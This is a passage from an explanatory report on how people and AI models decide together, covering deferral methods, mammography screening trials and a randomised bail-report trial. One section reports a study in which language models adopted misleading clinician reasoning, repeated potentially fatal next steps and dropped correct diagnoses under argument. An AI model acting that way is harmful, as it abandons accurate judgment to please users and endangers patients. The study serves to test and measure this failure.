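The physicians' scores, however, depended heavily on the test conditions. Allowing textbooks and web search raised them from 22% to 36%, which suggests that a baseline can change considerably when physicians have their usual resources. Journals publish cases like these because they are unusual, and the physicians who attempted them were generalists. Park cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that a hospital would normally send such patients to a specialist or a team of specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

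It also compared the system with physicians who worked without it, so it gives no direct evidence about how physicians and the system perform together. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's recommendations with physicians' own, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026). Begeek also reports that the panel arrangement added little in emergency cases, and that results depended strongly on the underlying language model. A buyer who used the same arrangement with a cheaper model could therefore not count on the same score.

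### Choosing a trial to borrow from

When the model is stronger than the person, past results are easier to transfer as a share of the gap between them:

- share of the gap closed = (team's score − person's score) / (model's score − person's score)

In the hotel-review experiment, the team closed 78% of the gap. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the team closed a little under 60% with the AI second and a little over 80% with the AI first. In the four clinical studies from the previous section where the model was stronger, the team closed between 26% (knee MRI) and 84% (endoscopy of inflammation), though the gap in the endoscopy study was only three points. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, the team closed almost none of the gap.

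Suppose a hospital finds that its physicians are right on 70% of past cases and a model on 90%. Closing 26% of the gap would bring the team to about 75%, and closing 84% would bring it to about 87%. Both estimates are above the physicians' accuracy but below the model's, so the hospital can reasonably expect augmentation, while complementarity is unlikely. Trials that resemble the hospital's own situation can narrow this wide range.

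The first thing to match between a past trial and a new setting is the relative skill of the person and the model. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams on average did better than the better of the two alone when the person was more accurate, and worse when the model was. Relative skill is also easy to measure, since it takes only past cases and the separate answers of the person and the model. A published trial is of little use for this purpose unless it reports scores for the person, the model and the team.

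Profession and experience affect how much people can improve with a model's help. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, trainees' accuracy on brain-tumour scans rose from 48.0% to 58.8% with a language model's suggestions. When they could list three diagnoses, they reached 81.1% with the suggestions, about the same as specialists without them. A department staffed by specialists can't expect to improve as much as the trainees did. But in the orthopaedic study, senior physicians gained nearly as much as mid-career ones, so seniority alone doesn't reliably predict the gain.

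A trial's participants should have about as much chance to learn as the people who will use the system. If participants saw the right answer after every case, the result may be too optimistic for a bail court, where judges see outcomes late and only for defendants who were released. The result of a trial with one short session may be too pessimistic for a clinic whose physicians will use the same model for a year and review its mistakes together.

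The stakes of real decisions are the hardest condition for a study to match. Everett and colleagues paid residents $100 and senior physicians $199 for an hour's work on written cases, where a wrong answer harmed nobody. A judge who releases someone against a model's advice may face public blame, and people change how much they rely on a model when others are watching (as described in an earlier section). Written cases also leave out questioning and examining the patient. Later sections discuss randomised trials in mammography screening and bail hearings, which come closer to real conditions.

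The last thing to check is which model the trial used. A newer model can change both the team's accuracy and whether the person or the model is stronger at the task. In the bird experiment, people were more accurate than the model. If a current model scored 88% on the same pictures, people would no longer be stronger, and there would be little reason to expect the team to beat the model by a similar margin.

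## Deciding which cases the person sees and what they are shown

The same physicians and model can perform well or badly together depending on how a hospital divides the cases between them. The physician can see every case with the model's output and choose when to accept it. Alternatively, the system can decide some cases itself and send the rest to the physician, which is called deferral.

Deferral can save far more of the physician's time because nobody looks at the cases the system keeps, but this is also its main risk. A physician who sees every patient can spot Meehl's broken leg in any of them, while a deferral system has to choose which patients to send without knowing what the physician would notice. Campagner and colleagues add that under deferral either the physician or the system makes the final judgment alone, which loses any gain from combining their estimates.

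A person who sees every case has to recognise when the model is right, which the clinical teams described earlier often failed to do. The law or an institution's rules may still require a person to see every case. In *Training Human-AI Teams*, Mozannar (2024) develops methods for teaching a system when to defer, if it may decide some cases, and for teaching people beforehand what the model does well and badly, if it may only advise.

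### How a system learns to defer

The simplest system sends the person every case on which the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that this ignores how good the person is. They imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, and a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should decide those cases despite its doubts. Their alternative, which they call learning to defer, scores the whole system. Let s be 1 if the system sends a case to the person and 0 if it decides the case itself:

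- system's loss = (1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss

They prove that this amounts to a fixed threshold only if the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all mistakes count equally:

- defer when the person's chance of being right on this kind of case ≥ the model's chance of being right on it

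This is the earlier rule for accepting a model's answer, except that the system applies it instead of the person. Mozannar and Sontag also count the person's time against deferring, so the system defers less often.

To train such a system, they add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. The model spreads its probability over the whole list, and training minimises this loss:

- loss = −log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of "defer"), with the second term counted only if the person got the case right

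Suppose the person is right on 80% of a certain kind of case, and the most likely answer is right on 70%. The loss is lowest when the model gives "defer" a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 44%, and the most likely answer 0.7/1.8, or 39%. "Defer" has the higher probability, so the case goes to the person. If the person were right on only 60%, the most likely answer would have the higher probability and the model would decide.

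Training the model and the deferral rule together can produce a better system than training the model first. For example, a model may be so simple that it can learn only one of two patterns.

| | Type A (60 cases) | Type B (40 cases) | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% right | 65% right | 83 |
| Model with pattern 1 | 90% right | 60% right | 78 |
| Model with pattern 2 | 60% right | 85% right | 70 |

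A model trained for its own accuracy learns pattern 1. The person is better than that model on both types, so the system sends every case to the person and gets 83 right. With joint training, the model learns pattern 2, and the system sends type A to the person and leaves type B to the model, which gets 57 + 34 = 91 right. But a more flexible model could learn both patterns and be right on 90% of type A and 85% of type B. Adding the deferral rule after training would then also give 91.

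Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, found the same pattern in experiments. Joint training also helped more when one kind of mistake cost more than the other. Their method treats the choice to consult the person as a fraction q during training:

- loss = penalty for the blend [q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's probabilities] + q × cost of consulting

When q is close to 1, the model's probabilities hardly affect the loss, so training concentrates on the cases the model will keep. On galaxy pictures labelled by volunteers and lymph-node slides read by pathologists, the combined system did better than either the people or the model alone. These tests used answers that people had already given, so nobody worked with the system itself. Only 127 of the slides had readings from pathologists working under realistic time pressure.

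### The data deferral needs, and what happens when people change

As with the estimates described earlier, a developer needs past cases with both known outcomes and people's unaided answers. Hospitals often have many cases with known outcomes but few with a separate unaided answer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) finds that, when people have answered only a small share of the cases, it is better to train the model first on all the cases and then train the deferral rule on the ones people answered. The method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also trains the two separately when data are limited, and it chooses among several experts who each have time for only so many cases.

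Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many decision makers when one person has given too few. If those decision makers are physicians, the rule that decides which cases a person sees will reflect the average physician, and it will send the wrong cases to a physician whose strengths are unusual. They tested their method on simulated decision makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

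A person's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared (their specificity) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule that assigns cases based on average accuracy would send them too few cases early on and too many later.

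Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule use the time and whether the person's recent answers were right. On chest X-rays, this raised the system's average score for ranking patients from 0.79 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The radiologist was simulated. The researchers took the pattern of fatigue from a study of real residents but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain in practice is unknown.

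In another test, on everyday pictures, most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue, and withholding the person's recent results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. Those results mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern. But the system gets results only for the cases it sends to the person, so if it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use records of these results to monitor individual workers.

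Deferring cases to people may change how well they perform. A physician who used to see a mixture of cases now sees mostly those that are hard for the model, so accuracy measured on the old mixture may not carry over. A hospital should measure accuracy again after the system starts.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

The best field evidence on dividing cases comes from breast screening, where two radiologists usually read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. At least one radiologist therefore still read every mammogram, and the risk score determined only whether a second did. The comparison group had standard double reading without AI.

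*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

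| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The share of women without cancer who were called back was about the same in both groups.

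The result for interval cancers is less conclusive than some reports suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12% reduction, which is the best estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers met their goal of showing that the AI workflow was at most 20% worse.

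The AI workflow found 76 more cancers at screening, but its group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups probably started with similar numbers of cancers. Many of the additional cancers must therefore be ones that would otherwise have been found after the two years, or would never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of that increase was high-grade. Results from later screening rounds should show how much the women gained from earlier detection.

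The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI software, made by Vara. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alert showed where to look. The radiologist could then change the decision or reject the alert.

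After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. The researchers have not yet reported interval cancers. Much of the increase was in cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

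The adjustment matters a lot because the two groups were not comparable. Radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and some used it for those tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had more women called back, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to account for the differences between the groups. Their results held under several alternative methods, but MASAI's random assignment gives much firmer support to the claim that AI did not increase false alarms.

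PRAIM also provides weaker evidence about workload than one of its estimates may suggest. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the mammograms tagged as normal, readings would fall by 56.7% and detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. This scenario was hypothetical, because radiologists in the study did read those mammograms, and in the AI group they found 20 cancers among them.

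### Why these results do not show that overrides were right

Both studies compare one way of organising screening with another. In MASAI, the AI group differed from the comparison group in the number of radiologists, the risk scores and the marks on the images, so any of these could explain the better result. Even if radiologists were often wrong to ignore the AI's marks, the workflow could still have produced a better result because the high-risk mammograms got more attention.

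In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156, slightly more than half. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts shown. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to use follow-up data to find out.

Neither study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so neither could test for complementarity. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, comes closer because it also assessed AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%), while AI alone found 2% fewer (from 7% fewer to 4% more). The radiologist may therefore have added a little to the AI's performance.

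The review also pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. On average, 13% more cancers were found, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The reviewers advise against using that figure because the three studies addressed different questions. A screening service that wants MASAI's results has to copy its workflow, including who reads which mammograms.

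Even a workflow copied from another site needs local adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran alongside normal care at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, the live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the system needed new thresholds. In a workflow like MASAI's, a wrong threshold would send too many mammograms to a second radiologist or leave high-risk ones with a single reader.

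### Confidence and explanations

For each case the person sees, the designer must also choose what to show. PRAIM's software tagged mammograms with the lowest scores as normal and could set off an alert for those with the highest, but it showed radiologists no prediction for the remaining 42% or so. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this design, because uncertain predictions made the radiologists in that experiment less accurate. PRAIM did not compare its display with one that showed every score, so the benefit of hiding uncertain predictions remains a reasonable guess.

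The "normal" tag carries its own risk, because the radiologist sees it before looking at the images. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. Some of that difference is reasonable, since clear images take less time to read. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce false alarms partly through automation bias, which would be harmful if the tag were wrong.

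In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot a model's mistakes, as designers had long hoped. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Teams of a person and the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

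Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found something similar in their 2023 study *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations sometimes highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, but the clinicians mostly didn't recognize this as a sign that the model was unreliable.

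Newer work suggests when explanations might help. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggests that people need to see the right answers afterwards, and in Guo and colleagues' house-price experiment, it helped to highlight where the model had information that people lacked. A highlight on an X-ray that the radiologist can already see provides neither the right answer nor new information. Explanations that cite sources raise a separate question, covered in the section on measuring acceptance and overrides.

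### A short list of possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, the screen can show a short list instead of one answer. A conformal prediction set is a list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. To build one, a developer takes past cases that were not in the training data and looks up the probability the model gave to the right answer in each. With 99 such cases, the cut-off for a 90% list is the tenth lowest of those probabilities. The list for a new case includes every answer whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

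Suppose the cut-off is 12%. If the model gives a skin lesion a 48% chance of being a melanoma, 31% a mole, 16% a keratosis and 5% something else, the list has three entries. If it gives another lesion a 93% chance of being a mole, the list has one. The length of the list shows how uncertain the model is. The method works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

The 90% rate is an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the past ones. The list could contain the right answer for 95% of patients with common conditions and 60% of those with rare ones. A higher rate isn't always better either, because it makes the lists longer. If the person must choose from the list, then

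- team's accuracy = share of lists that contain the right answer × person's accuracy on those lists

If a physician must choose from a list that includes the right answer in 90% of cases, and picks correctly 92% of the time when it is there, the physician will be right in 83% of all cases. Raising the first figure to 98% could require lists so long that the second fell to 82%, and the physician would then be right in only 80% of cases. Letting the physician choose an answer outside the list makes it possible to be right when the list omits the answer, but the physician then has to judge when that has happened.

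Experiments on image labelling from 2024 gave mixed results for conformal prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that vary in length. Cresswell and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people were more accurate with these lists than with lists of a fixed length. Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that the sets had no advantage over simpler displays for easy pictures but helped somewhat with pictures unlike those in the model's training data, especially when the sets were short.

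A list helps little when a question has only two answers. If a bail tool lists both "signature bond" and "cash bail", the judge learns only that the model is unsure and has to decide alone. This is one reason researchers often treat conformal prediction as a form of deferral.

### Who answers first

A designer can also require people to commit to an answer before they see the model's. This prevents them from simply copying the model and gives the hospital a record of unaided judgment, which it needs to work out whether the model helps. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this requirement with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

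Deciding before seeing the model's output suits people who follow a model too readily, but may worsen the decisions of people who already give it too little weight. PRAIM's alerts are a compromise, because they appear only after the radiologist has cleared a mammogram. The alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of cases, so the second look took little time.

With language models, the order also matters because the person's answer can change the model's, as it seems to have done in Everett and colleagues' trial. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone, then did so again after seeing a clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. Some of the reasoning came from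 an expert and included the right diagnosis. The rest was misleading, leaving out the right diagnosis and proposing next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, some of them dangerous.

Expert reasoning raised the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain came from copying, since the answer was in the text. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The models therefore helped least when clinicians had missed the diagnosis and most needed help.

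The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated at least once 78% of the misleading next steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal. GPT-5 with the most reasoning repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning repeated 11%. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32% to 5%, but also discarded about a fifth of the expert's helpful suggestions. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested, but did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

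These were simulations, and no clinician made a final decision after reading the output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. A hospital can cheaply repeat the test on the model it plans to use by running old cases with and without a wrong diagnosis in the prompt.

Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's analysis before giving it the clinician's reasoning, at least for models that are easily swayed. The clinician can still commit to an answer first if the software sends the model only the patient's details and hides the model's analysis until the clinician has answered. Keeping opinions out of the case description is difficult, because a referral note or a patient's record often names the diagnosis that someone already suspects.

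Once both answers are on the screen, the clinician may want to argue with the model. The value of the model's agreement then depends on how easily the model changes its answer. GPT-4o abandoned its wrong answer every time a clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also abandoned its right answer 97% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning changed its answer about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% of the time when the clinician was wrong.

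Suppose a clinician and a model disagree, and each has a 50% chance of being right. If GPT-4o then switches to the clinician's answer, the chance that the clinician is right rises only to 51%. If GPT-5 switches, it rises to about 80%. But GPT-5 also kept its wrong answer in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the clinician was right, so if it doesn't switch, that is weak evidence against the clinician. The software should keep the model's first answer visible throughout the discussion, so that clinicians don't mistake an agreement reached by arguing for an independent second opinion.

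## Running a trial that compares person, model and team

A court or hospital can find out whether its own people decide better with a model only by testing them, however carefully it designs its workflow. The basic trial shows people the model's output in a random half of cases, withholds it in the rest, and compares the decisions. The comparison is complicated because a decision often prevents anyone from observing the outcome that would show whether it was right, and because people change how they use the model as the trial goes on.

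There is now a good method for handling hidden outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 and applied it to the Dane County bail trial. There is no equally good remedy for changes in how people use the model, and these changes matter most when choosing whom to randomise.

### How the Dane County trial worked

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County calculated PSA scores for every new case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the judge received the printed report only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. The published analysis covers 1,891 people's first arrests, 948 with the report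 and 943 without.

The method makes two main assumptions. The report must be assigned at random, so that the two groups of defendants are alike on average. It must also affect what defendants do later only by changing the judge's decision.

A trial can easily break the assumption about defendants' later behaviour by accident. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, states that the lawyers on both sides also had access to the scores. A defence lawyer who warned a client about a high score might have changed how the client behaved. The judge could also attach conditions such as monitoring or drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. If the PSA report led the judge to add monitoring to signature bonds, those bonds would differ between the groups, and the comparison below would be inaccurate.

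### Outcomes that the decision hides

Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision correct if it fits what the defendant would do on a signature bond. Needless cash bail is a false positive, and a signature bond followed by a crime or a missed court date is a false negative. Court records show the outcome for everyone who got a signature bond, but nobody can know what people who had to post cash bail would have done without it.

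Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Lenders face it because they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The problem doesn't arise when the outcome is known whatever the person decides, as with old scans that have a confirmed diagnosis. A hospital can score the person, the model and the team against those diagnoses.

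The table uses the counts of new crimes that Imai and colleagues published for the trial.

| Per 100 cases | Without the report | With the report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime (true negative) | 52.4 | 53.1 | +0.7 |
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 22.4 | 21.3 | −1.1 |
| Cash bail, would have committed no crime (false positive) | unknown | unknown | −0.7 |
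| Cash bail, would have committed a crime (true positive) | unknown | unknown | +1.1 |

The last column has figures even where the others are blank. Apart from chance, the share of defendants who would commit no crime on a signature bond is the same in both groups, because the groups are random. Each of those defendants is either a true negative or a false positive, so

- true negatives with report + false positives with report = true negatives without + false positives without

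Moving terms across gives

- change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

True negatives can be observed, and they rose by 0.7 per 100 cases, so false positives must have fallen by 0.7. The total number of false positives is still unknown. When the judge decided without the report, anywhere from none to all of the 25 cash bail orders per 100 cases could have been false positives. The trial therefore measures how much the report changed the judge's accuracy, but not how accurate the judge was.

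With F as the cost of a false positive and N as the cost of a false negative, as in the section on costs, the report's effect on the average cost of mistakes is

- N × (change in false negatives) − F × (change in true negatives)

### What the report changed

The report changed who had to post cash bail, but the judge ordered it about as often with the report (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%). With the report, the share of all cases in which the judge ordered cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond fell from 9.4% to 7.4%, while the share in which the judge ordered cash bail as recommended rose from 15.8% to 18.2%. These shifts account for much of the rise in agreement between the judge's decisions and the recommendations, from 69.9% to 75.5%.

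Agreement rose, but accuracy did not detectably improve. In the table, mistakes fall by about 1.7 per 100 cases, with a simple 95% confidence interval from about 9 fewer mistakes to about 6 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' records and other characteristics, which should narrow the interval, and found no significant effect on mistakes for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They describe their estimates as relatively precise. The raw counts give reason for more caution, because their interval includes a drop of about nine mistakes per 100 cases, which would matter to a court.

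With figures like these and no adjustment, a trial of this kind would need about 8,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five mistakes per 100. The 1,891 cases were about 40% of those enrolled in the Dane County trial, so even the full trial had fewer than 8,200.

The data were also incomplete. The first analysis covered cases from the first 12 months of the trial and followed each for a year. It reported missed court dates in 29% of the 1,891 cases, whereas the later paper reports 18% and describes its data only as slightly updated. Such a large difference between versions of a dataset shows why a court should define its outcomes precisely before starting a trial.

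Griffin and colleagues had the full data and compared defendants' outcomes with and without the report, without classifying each decision as right or wrong. The report influenced some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the report was available and 58% when it wasn't. But across all defendants, 28% committed a new crime when the report was available and 27% when it wasn't, and missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly.

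Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores did a poor job of separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low risk scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail itself rarely changed behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect risk score could not have done much to reduce misconduct. The result also fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

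### Scoring a model that never decided a case

The PSA never decided bail on its own in Dane County, but researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in every case, including those where staff withheld the report, and compare that with what the judge did.

In this hypothetical example, the judge and the score agree in 72 of 100 cases. They make the same mistakes there, so those cases drop out of the comparison. In another 20, the score recommends cash bail but the judge grants a signature bond, and records later show that 14 of these people stayed out of trouble and 6 committed a crime. In the last 8, the score recommends a signature bond but the judge orders cash bail, so nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. The table shows the two extremes, in which either none or all of these 8 would have committed a crime.

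| Score alone compared with the judge | If all 8 would have stayed out of trouble | If all 8 would have committed a crime |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 6 more | 14 more |
| False negatives | 6 fewer | 2 more |
| All mistakes | no difference | 16 more |

The true values lie between the columns. The score alone certainly makes more false positives than the judge, but it could make more or fewer false negatives. The uncertainty comes only from the 8 cases where the judge acts and the model would not, so the range narrows as such cases become rarer. In Dane County, they made up 9.4% of the group without the report and 7.4% of the group with it. Because the two groups are alike, outcomes that the judge's decisions reveal in one group also help to narrow the range for the other.

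The real results resemble the example. For all three outcomes, following the PSA alone would have led to clearly more needless cash bail than the judge ordered, but the estimates were mostly too uncertain to show which would have produced more false negatives. For new violent crime, the PSA alone also made more mistakes overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues make the same claim about missed court dates in their introduction, but their analysis of how to weigh the two kinds of mistake leaves that comparison undecided when both count equally.

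The same calculation works for any model that can give a recommendation on the recorded cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an openly available language model that is now well out of date. They gave it the PSA's inputs and prompted it for a yes-or-no decision on cash bail. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's and included more mistakes overall. But the judge also had the arresting officer's affidavit and heard the lawyers, and the prompt did not state how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. The test therefore shows little about what a current model could do with the full file. It is easy to repeat because Ben-Michael and colleagues have released the data and a software package for the method.

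The researchers also searched for a simple rule on when to give the judge the report, using new crime as the outcome. Under the best rule, the judge would see it only when the PSA flagged a risk of violence and the other two scores were fairly high. Compared with never showing the report, this cut mistakes by about one per 100 cases. A rule for when to follow the PSA outright also selected extreme cases, and it improved the worst-case result by 0.4 mistakes per 100. Both gains are small, and the researchers estimated them from the same data they used to find the rules, so a court should test such a rule on new cases before adopting it.

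### How the costs change the answer

In the example, whether the judge or the score is better depends on F and N. If needless bail is worse than a missed crime, the judge is better at both extremes of how the 8 unseen people could have behaved. If it is less bad, the answer depends on how they would have behaved. The score is not certain to be better under any weighting of the two mistakes, because in the worst case it makes more of both.

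Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated this comparison with needless bail counted as anywhere from one hundredth to 100 times as bad as the outcome being studied. When that outcome was a missed court date, the judge alone was preferable to the PSA alone if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the PSA alone was not shown to be preferable at any ratio tested.

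The violent-crime result does not cover many reasonable views. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless bail has a ratio of 0.1, and at that ratio the trial does not show whether the judge or the algorithm is better. "The judge beats the algorithm" is therefore too strong a summary. The evidence favours the judge for people who take needless bail fairly seriously, but does not settle the comparison for those who mainly want to prevent violence.

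A deeper problem is that the method judges a decision only by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. It therefore counts cash bail as correct for someone who would commit a crime either way, even though bail would not prevent that crime. If about 27% of defendants would commit a crime after release and only about 5% respond to bail, most of the "correct" cash bail orders prevent no crime. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead divides defendants into four types.

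| On release without bail | On cash bail | Effect of cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| No crime | No crime | Needless |
| No crime | Crime | Counterproductive |
| Crime | No crime | Prevents a crime |
| Crime | Crime | Makes no difference |

Nobody observes the same person under both decisions, so distinguishing these types requires a stronger assumption, that the researchers recorded everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That would be hard to believe in Dane County, where lawyers spoke at live hearings. It is more plausible in the trial that Imai and colleagues analyse, which covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from a file without a hearing, and the researchers obtained nearly everything in it, including the officers' affidavits, which they turned into data using a language model.

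The Utah trial also shows that a court relying on another county's result could easily get the direction of the effect wrong. The PSA was harsher than the judge in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges in Utah. Utah judges ordered cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the report and 46.1% with it. The share of people they released without bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Whether that was an improvement depended on how the harms were weighed. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of cash bail itself, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the report.

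Both trials also rely on recorded outcomes. In Utah, a new crime means an arrest or citation, and a missed court date means the court issued a warrant, so an undetected crime counts as good behaviour. Some defendants given a signature bond stay in custody for other reasons, such as an immigration hold, and they count as successes because neither outcome can occur in jail.

### People learn during a trial

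The calculations so far treat each case as separate, but in Dane County the same person decided cases in both groups. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part, though Griffin and colleagues refer to court commissioners in the plural, so the full trial may have involved more. A judge who sees the report in every other case may apply its lessons to the rest, or may ignore it altogether to treat everyone consistently.

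Raji and Liu describe three ways earlier cases can affect later ones. People may pay more attention to a tool the more often they see it, and less once it has raised more alarms than they can handle or after they see it make mistakes. Suppose a judge would use the tool's report routinely only if it came with at least 60% of cases. A trial that provides it in half of cases would find no effect because the judge would ignore it, even though a full rollout would have a large effect.

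*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial may fail to distinguish. The accuracies in this table are hypothetical.

| Physician's history with the model | Decides this case | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Without it | 70% |
| Never used it | With it, for the first time | 76% |
| Used it for months | With it | 73% |
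| Used it for months | Without it | 66% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 6 points. This gain shrinks by 3 points after months of use, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. The global effect, the difference between always and never having the model, is therefore a gain of 3 points. A hospital needs to know this figure before a rollout. The last row shows the skilling effect. Physicians who lose the model after months of use do 4 points worse than if they had never had it, which matters if the software goes down.

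A short trial would show the 6-point difference but not how it changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026, and only 51 examined such changes.

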